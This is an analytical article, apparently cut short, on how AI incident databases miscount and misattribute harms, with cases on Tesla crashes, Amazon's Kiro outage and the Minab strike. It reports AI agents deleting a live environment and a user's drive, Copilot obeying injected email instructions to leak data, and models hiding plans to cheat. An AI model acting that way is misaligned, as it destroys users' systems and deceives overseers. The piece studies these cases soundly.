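# Misattribution and reporting bias in AI incident databases

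## How AI incidents are collected and what a count contains

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly led to harm. Entries include fatal car crashes, wrongful arrests, faked celebrity endorsements, and invented citations in court filings. The best-known general collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. All three rely mostly on news stories.

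Raw incident totals are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, or how much more dangerous it has become, though people quote them as evidence of both. Some records attribute a harm to an AI system when something else caused it. Some events are counted more than once, and others are combined into a single record. Journalists are also far more likely to cover vivid cases than dull ones, which biases any collection built from their reporting.

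A *report* is one article, court filing or submission about an event. A *record* is one database entry, which may gather many reports. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), which introduced AIID, gives the example of incident 3, on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which then held 18 reports under one identifier. Published totals normally count records.

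### Who runs the databases and what they admit

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, launched the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2020 with the backing of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and govern jointly with civil society groups. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. In mid-November 2026, the AIID home page showed incident numbers up to 1828. This is only a rough guide to the database's size, because editors retire some numbers when they merge records.

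The founding paper counted an event as an incident only if an AI system had "caused, or very nearly caused" real-world harm. The wording has since loosened. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". A system is implicated if sources allege that it played an important part in the chain of events, even if it was not the sole or main cause and no one has proved a defect. Editors apply a rough but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), most decisions depend on whether someone is alleging that the event meets the criteria.

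AIID defines near harm narrowly. It counts an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. AIID classes harms that have not yet occurred or been detected separately, as "issues". For example, a demonstration that small changes to a street sign can fool an image classifier is an issue until someone exploits the weakness.

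AIM uses the OECD's definitions, which governments increasingly treat as the reference point. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one or more of these harms: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident but has not.

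Under that wording, a near miss seems to be a hazard because no harm occurred, but AIM has labelled at least one as an incident. In a record from December 2026, a romance scammer tried to deceive an 81-year-old man in Taiwan with AI-generated pictures, and bank staff and police intervened before he lost any money. The model that labelled the event for AIM classified it as an incident, although its output described the harm as averted. AIID's guide contains almost the same case, with a cloned voice instead of pictures, and classifies it as near harm, which AIID also counts as an incident. The two databases can therefore reach the same label from different definitions, and presumably reach different labels in other cases.

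In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,672 incidents and hazards combined, more than ten times AIID's highest number. Of the seventeen newest records with a visible explanation of their label, nine were incidents and eight were hazards. The hazards included an investor's warning that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction and a $10 million fund from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, intended to prepare for AI-driven threats to encryption. Both may deserve policymakers' attention, but neither is a harm, so the combined total is not a count of harms.

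The AIAAIC Repository has the widest scope of the three. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, an open resource independent of government and industry. AIAAIC publishes its records as a spreadsheet, which held over 850 entries in 2022. Its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, invites reports of both incidents and controversies "driven by or relating to" AI, algorithms or automation. AIAAIC states there that it is particularly interested in cases of demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. A record may therefore describe a public controversy over an ordinary algorithm that injured no one.

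### From article to record

*Initial Collection Methodology*, published by the AI Incident Database (AIID), describes how a research assistant, Sam Yoon, gathered the database's first records. He started with lists of links that two researchers had already compiled, searched Google for key words taken from them, and opened promising results from the first three pages. He left out hypothetical cases and those without real harm. Because no law required AI incidents to be reported, as American law requires for airline accidents, the collection could contain only events notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. According to the same page, the contents should be regarded as "public incidents", not as all incidents known to the industry.

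Today anyone can submit an article through a web form, with its title, author, publication date and text. An editor checks whether the source describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, and a harm or credible near harm, and whether it gives enough evidence to support the essentials. The editor then searches the existing records by company, product, place and distinctive phrase. A new article, later lawsuit or regulator's inquiry about a known event becomes another report under the existing number, and only a new event gets a new number. The editor dates the new event, writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved.

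A small number of people add incidents to the AI Incident Database. In mid-2026, the leaderboard on its *About* page credited Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. Atherton's incidents make up about half the database, even measured against November's highest number.

AIM works on another scale and almost without people. Event Registry, a commercial news platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and gathers those about the same happening into clusters, which it tags by topic. AIM takes the clusters tagged with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving car or facial recognition, about 1,000 of them daily. What follows is the work of language models from OpenAI:

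1. A small model, GPT-4o mini, looks at the summary of each cluster and discards those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. A larger one, GPT-4o, then labels the survivors as incident, hazard or unrelated.
2. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the commonest label wins. If a cluster starts as an incident but two of its three articles look like hazards, it becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies, the cluster drops out.
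3. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, type of harm, severity, country and other fields. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, which the pipeline selects by the outlet's rank in its own country.
4. The software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the ten closest summaries already in AIM. The model decides whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. If not, AIM gains a record.

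The pipeline runs every day on events one to four days old. The published method includes no step in which a person reads the articles, and the OECD states that it does not independently verify their content. Before November 2024, AIM used older machine learning techniques, and the OECD has been relabelling the earlier records to match the newer method. Two further classes, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", appear in the explanations attached to December 2026 records, but the methodology does not describe them.

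Even the number of incidents and hazards collected each day is uncertain. The methodology puts it at around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another. The OECD listed about 14,636 records at the end of April 2026, so the total grew by roughly 23 a day between then and early December, though relabelling of old events may account for part of the increase.

The AI Incident Tracker, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosts, uses language models to classify AIID's reports and collects no events of its own. The models apply five taxonomies, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). One of these, described on MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page, rates severity from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories of harm. Any gap in AIID's coverage is therefore also a gap in the Tracker's, however reliable the models are. MIT warns of sampling bias and calls the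 patterns indicative.

### What the databases were for and what people do with them

McGregor's case for creating AIID was that AI companies kept making the same mistakes because they had no shared archive of failures like those in aviation and computer security. The database would show what can go wrong when someone deploys a given kind of system. He imagined a product manager planning a recommender for children, who would find the record of YouTube Kids suggesting unsuitable videos. A risk officer about to launch automatic translation would learn of a man who was arrested because software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". An engineer working on self-driving cars would read about a woman in China who was shamed for jaywalking because a camera system detected her face on the side of a bus.

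One good record is enough for all of these readers. The engineer can add a test for faces on buses without knowing how often such errors happen, and a duplicate record wastes at most a few minutes of her time. Missing records are a problem for these readers only if a whole type of failure is missing.

McGregor also complained that researchers could not show how the rate of incidents in policing was changing over time, and noted that a search for "policing" in AIID returned 14 distinct incidents. Calculating a rate requires a measure of how much the technology is used, which a searchable archive of incidents does not provide. For aviation, which he takes as his model, McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in fatalities since 1970, adjusted for the number of miles passengers flew. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much police use AI.

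Later uses mostly serve that second purpose. MIT's tracker charts reported incidents by year, risk domain and severity. The OECD wants AIM to supply evidence for policy and, over time, to reveal patterns of risk. AIM's front page also states that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, a comparison that doesn't account for how much AI is used. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) suggested creating a mandatory federal repository and linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems. Academics also use the records. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) draws on AIAAIC's entries to develop a taxonomy of privacy and ethical incidents and the factors that contributed to them.

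Incident data also attracts commercial interest. The AI Incident Database (AIID) links McGregor's work to building "the capacity to insure" AI risks, and in January 2026 it announced a trial partnership that gives independent AI safety and compliance organisations early access to its data. To price a policy, an insurer has to know how likely a loss is per car, per hospital or per million conversations. AIID's editors do not claim to provide these rates, and Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias.

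### The parts of a count

How far a count can stray from a rate becomes clearer once its parts are separate. For a given kind of harm over a given period,

**N = E × h × p × d + F**

N is the number of records. E is exposure, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or loan decisions made. The rate h is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, so E × h is the number of harmful events that happened. The inclusion probability p is the chance that such an event enters the database, and d is the average number of records per recorded event. F is the number of records in which AI caused no harm.

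People who ask whether AI is getting safer usually want to know h, and rearranging the formula gives h = (N − F) / (E × p × d). The database supplies N directly. Rereading the records carefully and researching the events behind them can yield estimates of d and F. E and p can't be estimated from the records alone, because the records don't show how often people used a system or how many harms went unrecorded.

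All of these terms change over time. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that AIID gained 109 incident numbers between February and April 2026, and Atherton's next instalment reports 148 between May and July. This 36 per cent rise does not necessarily mean that the problem worsened, because the counts also depend on where editors look. In the first of those quarters, Atherton was running concentrated searches of Balkan and other south-eastern European news for events that the database had missed. The additions included several Croatian scam videos from 2024 and one from 2023 with the footballer Luka Modrić. These searches raised p for old events in one region.

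F is above zero by AIID's own account. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) devised a stricter test for coding the records, which requires that an entity experienced harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page states that not every incident in the collection passes this test. When the question is about actual harm, near misses count towards F, as does every correctly labelled hazard in AIM's combined total.

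The value of d depends on what counts as an event. In November 2026 AIID had one record for a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and one for an autonomous bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody. Each record adds one to N. If each scam victim counts as a separate harmful event, then d for that case is less than one in 20,000.

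To see how the terms combine, suppose people use an AI service a million times in the first year and three million times in the second, while the service becomes twice as safe.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (E) | 1,000,000 uses | 3,000,000 uses |
| Harmful events per use (h) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harmful events (E × h) | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Inclusion probability (p) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
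| Records per recorded event (d) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Records without AI harm (F) | 5 | 20 |
| **Records (N)** | **35** | **170** |

In the first year, the database captures 20 of the 1,000 harmful events. These produce 30 records, and F adds 5, for a total of 35. In the second year, it captures 75 of 1,500 harmful events. These produce 150 records, and F adds 20, for a total of 170. The count has risen almost fivefold, while the rate of harm has halved. The number of people harmed did rise, and for a hospital or a court that may be the number that matters. But harmful events grew by only half, while p grew by a factor of 2.5, perhaps because newspapers had become interested in the subject.

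Dividing by exposure does not fix the comparison. There were 35 records per million uses in the first year and about 57 in the second, so the corrected figure still rises by more than 60 per cent even though the true rate fell by half. The error can also hide an increase in harm. If the second year had brought 2,000 harmful events but less press interest, with p down to 0.01 and everything else as in the first year, the database would again have shown 35 records despite a doubling of harm.

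## Involved in a harm or the cause of it: how records mislabel causes

To estimate F, the number of records in which AI caused no harm, someone has to review each record and decide what caused the harm. Many records don't contain enough information for that. They show only that an AI system was involved, and headline writers, classification software and readers then treat the system as the cause.

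### Five causal roles

Suppose a hospital has an AI tool that suggests drug doses, and a patient dies of an overdose. A newspaper reports that the hospital "used AI to set doses". Five different events could have led to that report.

| Causal role | What happened at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | The tool suggested ten times the right dose. Staff used it as its maker advised and carried out all the normal checks. |
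| Misuse | The tool worked properly. A member of staff used it to work out a lethal dose and poisoned the patient. |
| Contribution | The tool suggested ten times the right dose, and the hospital had abolished the second check that would have caught the mistake. |
| Presence | The tool suggested the right dose. A nurse misread the label on the bottle. |
| No involvement | The tool was offline that day, and a doctor miscalculated the dose by hand. |

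A database could file any of these cases under the same title, but they belong in different totals. A total for harm done by faulty AI should include the malfunction and the contribution. A total for all the harm that AI makes possible should also include the poisoning. Neither should include the nurse's slip or the doctor's arithmetic.

Misuse makes up a large part of AIID. Its roundup for February to April 2026 sorts 109 new incident numbers into eleven groups. Scams with faked media account for 22, political misinformation and influence operations for 16, sexual abuse and harassment with synthetic images for 11, and cyberattacks and similar abuse for 5. These four groups hold 54 records, about half the total, and consist largely of people using AI to deceive or injure others. Only seven records are in the group for coding agents and other workflow tools that went wrong, such as an agent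 that reportedly wiped a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a cache. Atherton describes the cyber cases as misuse rather than malfunction, but the total of 109 doesn't separate the two. A deepfake generator that produces a convincing Elton John for a scammer has not malfunctioned, so an increase in such scams is not evidence that AI systems have become less reliable.

AI systems probably also often contribute to harms without being the only cause. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* attributes many of 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 to poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law.

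### The missing premise

People seldom spell out the reasoning that turns involvement into cause. Written out, it has three steps:

1. An AI system was involved in a chain of events that ended in harm.
2. If the system had behaved differently, or had not been there, the harm would not have happened.
3. Therefore the system was a cause of the harm.

News reports usually give evidence that an AI system was involved in a harm, then state that it caused the harm. That conclusion follows only if the harm would not have happened without the system. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) concede in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that causation in this sense is "inherently counterfactual" and may be impossible to establish. The database's but-for test uses the right criterion, but an editor with a handful of news articles can often establish only that someone alleges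 the system meets it.

The counterfactual also depends on whether the alternative is a dosing tool that worked or no tool at all. The comparison with a working tool matters for explaining the death, which the tool's error caused. Deciding whether to keep the tool requires a comparison with doctors working by hand. If they make tenfold errors just as often, the hospital would be no safer without the tool.

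If a harm would not have happened without an AI system's failure, the system is a cause of the harm, but usually not the only one, because most accidents have several. This but-for test gives the wrong answer when two failures would each have been enough to cause the harm. If a tool suggests a fatal dose and the nurse also picks up a bottle of fatal strength, correcting either mistake alone would not have saved the patient, so neither would count as a cause under the test.

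Reporters can rarely establish step 2. The logs that would show what the system did usually belong to the company that built or used it, which has a commercial interest in what they show. Official investigations can take years, while most coverage appears within days. AI is also often the reason an event is news. Few national newspapers would report a 13-hour fault in a billing dashboard if an engineer had caused it by hand.

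### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, disrupted Cost Explorer in one region of mainland China. Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which can suggest code and also change computer systems itself.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires. A senior employee described at least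 two such outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". A second reportedly involved a different Amazon tool, Q Developer.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

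Amazon's published reply does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The two accounts differ mainly over which factor to call the cause, and both can be partly true. Narrower permissions would presumably have stopped Kiro from deleting anything important, so the access controls were a cause, as Amazon maintains. But if the newspaper's sources are right, a smaller repair would have avoided the outage even with the same permissions, so Kiro's choice of repair was also a cause.

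Attributing an outage to user error therefore doesn't rule out AI as a cause. Amazon's point about other tools shows that outages of this kind can happen without AI, but not that AI made no difference to this one. Amazon would have a better argument if engineers with the same permissions and the same task deleted live environments as often as the AI tool does. The company said that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but its statement contains no figures.

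Peer review would guard equally well against a careless engineer and a careless agent, so The Decoder's objection that the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with simple user error seems weak. The adoption target reported in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* is more relevant to Amazon's own part in the outage. Amazon's leadership had set a goal for 80 per cent of staff to use Kiro every week and was tracking adoption closely. If the company was pressing engineers to use an agent that inherited their permissions, AI's involvement was less of a coincidence than Amazon suggests.

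The public evidence best supports the label "contribution". Whether Kiro also malfunctioned depends on the engineer's instructions, which neither side has published. A clean rebuild would not be a malfunction if the engineer asked for one.

The text of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) is careful about causation. Its title describes Kiro as "reportedly implicated", and its description includes Amazon's denial. The structured fields, which researchers count, are much less careful. A sentence built from them alleges that AWS, Kiro and Cost Explorer developed and deployed an AI system that harmed AWS customers. Cost Explorer is listed as an implicated AI system, although its only known involvement is that it stopped working. An automatic classification under MIT's taxonomy gives the main cause as "AI". That field records which party the reports *present* as the main cause, but a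 chart built from it is unlikely to distinguish this from the actual cause.

The evidence that Kiro deleted the environment also comes only from the Financial Times's unnamed sources, even though the record lists five reports. Three of the reports are news articles relaying the newspaper's story, one is Amazon's reply, and one is a blog post.

The OECD's AIM record, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), which a language model wrote, goes further by describing Kiro's changes as "unauthorized" and concluding that Kiro's malfunction directly caused harm. But the newspaper reported that the engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. The record also counts a cost dashboard as critical infrastructure. It mentions Amazon's explanation but dismisses it because the tool's autonomous actions were "central", which doesn't show that the tool malfunctioned.

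### Early reports and later findings

Investigators sometimes establish what happened, and their findings can completely overturn a record. On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla left a residential road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire, killing two men. Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) reported that authorities believed the driver's seat had been empty, and that it was unclear whether the driver-assistance system was on. Newser (2021) went further and said the car was "apparently" in autopilot mode, which is a natural inference if nobody was driving.

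According to The Verge's *Tesla claims someone was in the driver’s seat in deadly Texas crash* (2021), investigators at the scene were "100 percent certain" that the driver's seat was empty, and the men's wives had heard them discussing Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, minutes before the crash. Tesla disagreed. Its engineers had found the steering wheel deformed, which suggested that someone had been sitting behind it.

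Tesla was right. Six months after the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2021), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported that both the driver's and the passenger's seats had been occupied. Fortune (2023) explained that the driver had apparently climbed into the back after the impact, and that Autopilot could not have worked on that street because the street had no lane lines. Shepardson and Jin, reporting for Reuters, quoted the board's finding that the car's data showed no use of Autopilot at any time while this owner had the car. NTSB's final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* (February 2023), gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

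In 2024, the year after the final report, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 337* still had the title "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas, Killing Two People". ACC is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. According to a later Newser update citing Reuters, Tesla's version of it was not in use either. All nine reports then in the record dated from 2021, so none covered the final finding. The MIT classification correctly named a human as the main cause but wrongly filed the crash under "overreliance and unsafe use". Overreliance does not fit because the driver had not switched the system on. The right label is no involvement, and the record belongs in F.

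AIM now holds a record of a crash at much the same stage as the Spring crash was in April 2021. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) concerns a Tesla that left the road in Katy, Texas, in 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The summary reports the driver's statement that the car was on automated driving assistance, but the explanation of the label presents that statement as a finding, describing the death as "directly linked" to Autopilot and as direct harm. The driver may well be telling the truth, but a driver who has just killed someone has an obvious reason to blame the car.

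The strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, is harder to classify, because accounts have shifted both toward and away from blaming AI and the official findings remain unpublished. American missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Suspicion soon fell on AI. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir targeting software that incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

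A preliminary military inquiry pointed to a cause other than AI. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a military target because the site was once part of the naval base next door. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades. Investigators later learned that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because the military's databases were not connected. This evidence does not support the claim that AI picked out the school.

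The claim "Humans, not AI" was also premature. In July, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that there was still no final public account. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed overreliance on AI as one of several failures, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) reported this accurately, but the article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI. If Bloomberg's account of the review is right, AI was a contributing factor. People supplied the false label, and the military relied on software in place of analysts' manual checks, which might have caught it.

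Some of the disagreement about Minab concerns responsibility, not causation. Futurism reported that officials told the New York Times the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigation found. That description would apply whatever the software did, so it is not evidence about the software's role. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places the strike in a series of mistaken American attacks, including two in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. Holding the Pentagon responsible for the deaths leaves open whether its software made them more likely.

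### When the software may not be AI

Some records involve systems that may not have been AI at all. In January 2026, according to AIID, a navigation system on a double-decker bus in Spokane, Washington, directed the bus to a low bridge, and seven people were injured. A month later, an Amazon delivery van got stuck on the Broomway, a tidal path off the Essex coast in England, after GPS sent it across the flats.

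A satellite navigation device calculates its position from satellite signals, and routing software searches a map for a quick route. Neither task needs machine learning, though some services use it to predict traffic. If the bus's map lacked the height of the bridge, the fault was a missing number in a table. Atherton's description of the group that includes both records refers to "automated systems" and "software assumptions". The group has seven records, or five if routing software is not counted as AI.

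There is a reasonable case for counting incidents involving satellite navigation as AI incidents. The harm to an injured passenger is the same whichever technique chose the road, and drivers who trust a route too much may behave like people who trust a chatbot too much. But Engadget also mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software. That outage was far more disruptive than the one in December, and if routing software is AI, it is hard to see why Amazon's automation software isn't. Anyone who counts the stranded van as an AI incident also has to count every journey with satellite navigation as a use of AI when calculating the incident rate, which would then be tiny.

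### Marking causes as known or potential

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor introduced in 2022, gives AIID a way to record technical causes without overstating them. For each incident, a coder records what the system was meant to do, which AI methods it used, and which technical failures led to the harm. The coder marks each entry as known or potential, attaches the passage from the reports that supports it, and explains the choice. When better evidence arrives, another expert can see the reasoning and upgrade or downgrade the entry.

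For the Kiro outage, an annotator could record software maintenance as a known goal and poor planning by the agent as a potential failure. Anyone counting technical failures could then report two totals, one with only known causes and one that adds potential causes. The difference between the totals would be the number of causes that experts guessed.

However, a "known" label is only as reliable as its source. In April 2021, a coder could have quoted investigators who were certain that nobody was driving the Tesla. GMF is also designed to identify technical failures that led to harm, so it fits malfunction and contribution much better than the other roles. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it does not suit deepfakes and other malicious uses, where the technology did not fail, or harms to society that did not result from a technical failure. Incidents that last for years are also hard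 to label, because the developer may have replaced the system several times. In 2024, only 188 of more than 750 incidents had GMF labels.

Public sources also limit how precise a label can be. AIID used GMF to attribute offensive remarks by the Korean chatbot Luda to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that with more information, an investigator could find out, for instance, whether the instructions given to human raters had biased the feedback used in training.

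### The evidence a causal finding needs

Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators of AI incidents should look for a chain of causes, as aviation investigators do. They divide the possible causes of an AI agent's failure into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, such as a vague request, a tool with too much access or a web page containing hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

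One failure can involve all three factors. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Copilot's filters did not stop the email (a system factor), and an attacker could send it to an inbox that Copilot could read (a contextual factor). Copilot also followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and obeyed anyway. These two failures may need different repairs, but public advisories don't contain enough detail to tell which one occurred.

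To settle such questions in a case like the Kiro outage, investigators need records of the inputs and outputs of each part of the agent, its exact version and recent changes, and the tools it could use.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the engineer ask for a rebuild or a small fix? | The engineer's prompt and Kiro's standing instructions |
| Did Kiro ask permission, and did anyone grant it? | The log of requests and approvals |
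| Did Kiro treat the environment as live or disposable? | Its written reasoning and the information its tools returned |
| Would normal permissions have blocked the deletion? | The access settings on the day |
| Would an engineer without Kiro have done the same? | Records of similar repairs by hand |

The last question, whether a person would have done better, can't be answered with only the information Ezell and colleagues ask for. Logs can show how an agent came to delete something, but comparing the agent with a person requires data from other occasions.

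Even complete logs may not show why a model acted, because its written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. Models penalised for openly planning to cheat can learn to hide the plan. Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The Financial Times story appeared about two months after the Kiro outage, so under a 30-day rule the logs would have been deleted by then unless someone had decided to keep them.

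In the Kiro case, the evidence probably exists. Amazon reviews its failures through an internal process called Correction of Error, and the Financial Times reported an internal post-mortem. Such a review could examine all four levels of the scheme that aviation uses to classify human error. It could treat the weekly usage goal as a possible organisational influence, the lack of a second approver as a failure of supervision, the broad permissions as a precondition, and the deletion as the unsafe act. Outsiders can list these possible factors but can't establish how much each mattered.

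Ezell and colleagues conclude that public databases cannot support a proper root-cause analysis, and they see more promise in regulators, who can compel companies to hand over evidence. Until regulators do so, most causal labels in public databases are summaries of allegations, and a record is more useful if it shows how good the evidence for each label is. Drug-safety specialists have long had formal scales for judging evidence of causation.

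### Harms in which nobody noticed the AI

Databases also miss AI's role in some harms, and a denial can be enough to hide it. In March 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided a divorce appeal in which one lawyer's brief relied on non-existent cases and invented quotations. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*, an entry in an online tracker, lists it as an AI case but notes that the lawyer denied using AI and that the other side made the allegation. The court said only "potentially AI-generated", according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). On that evidence a strict coder might have removed the case. But the lawyer later admitted in an affidavit that he had drafted the brief with a generative AI tool and had not checked the citations, according to Divorce.law, which draws on local news reports. The right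 label is contribution, because the tool invented sources and the lawyer failed to catch them.

Tesla's denial was true, but this lawyer's was false. Both had an interest in the answer, and so did their accusers in the Nebraska case. A denial should lower confidence in a causal label until there is better evidence, but it shouldn't settle the matter.

More often, nobody has to deny that AI was involved, because nobody suspects it. For example, a person who is refused a loan sees the refusal but not the model that produced it. Paeth and colleagues point out that some harms are spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Developers and the organisations that use their systems could report some of these incidents, but they rarely do. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* warns that, as a result, causes inside those organisations are missing or under-represented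 in its sample.

A database may also record an incident years after it happens. In 2026, AIID added a record about a 2022 sinus operation in which a surgical navigation system allegedly gave faulty guidance and the patient had a stroke. A count based on AIID would have missed the case for about four years, and the system may still turn out not to have caused the stroke.

Wrongly blaming AI for a harm and failing to notice its role do not cancel out, because the two errors tend to affect different systems. People most easily blame famous, visible systems, such as a Tesla or a chatbot, while the AI that goes unnoticed tends to be software behind an institution's decisions. Missed cases are also harder to correct. An auditor can find false attributions by rereading the database, but not harms whose AI component nobody recognised, because the database has no record of them.

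## What counts as one incident: duplicates, split events and merged events

A count of AI incidents needs a rule for where one incident ends and the next begins, even when everyone agrees that an AI system caused the harm. The rule hardly matters when a robot crushes a worker's hand, but when a chatbot gives thousands of people the same bad advice over a year, the rule determines whether the total rises by one or by thousands.

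There are four ways databases depart from keeping one record per event. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist in March, and she sues the robot's maker in September.

| Fault | What the database holds | Records | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Two records of the March collision, one from a local paper and one from a national paper | 2 | 1 |
| Split event | One record of the collision and one of the lawsuit | 2 | 1 |
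| Merged events | One record that covers this collision and four others | 1 | 5 |
| Composite record | One record of an article warning that robots are hurting more cyclists | 1 | Unknown |

An editor can delete a duplicate without losing anything. Split records have to be combined, because each contains information the other lacks. The lawsuit, for example, may contain the best evidence of what the robot did. An editor can divide a merged record if its sources describe the five collisions separately. A composite record is the hardest to repair, because its source may not describe any particular collision.

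In the formula for N, duplicates and split events raise d, the average number of records per recorded event, and merged events lower it. A composite record belongs in F if it describes no actual harm. If it describes real harms to a large group, it represents an unknown number of them. These errors might happen to cancel out in the total, but they would still distort any breakdown by company or type of harm.

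### AIM's four-day limit

AIM adds articles to an event for four days after the event first appears. The OECD warns in its methodology that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Four days covers the peak of most news coverage but not the lawsuits and official findings that follow. The NTSB's two announcements about the Spring, Texas, crash came six months and 22 months after it. Under AIM's present method, each could have become a new incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that articles about an incident often appear months or years later, and they expect the four-day limit to have a real effect on AIM's totals.

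The software does get another chance to catch a late article, when it looks for the ten closest summaries already in AIM. It measures closeness by how nearly two summaries' lists of numbers, **a** and **b**, point in the same direction:

**cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)**

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. Two summaries with the same meaning should score close to 1, and unrelated ones much lower. A language model then decides whether any of the ten describes the same event.

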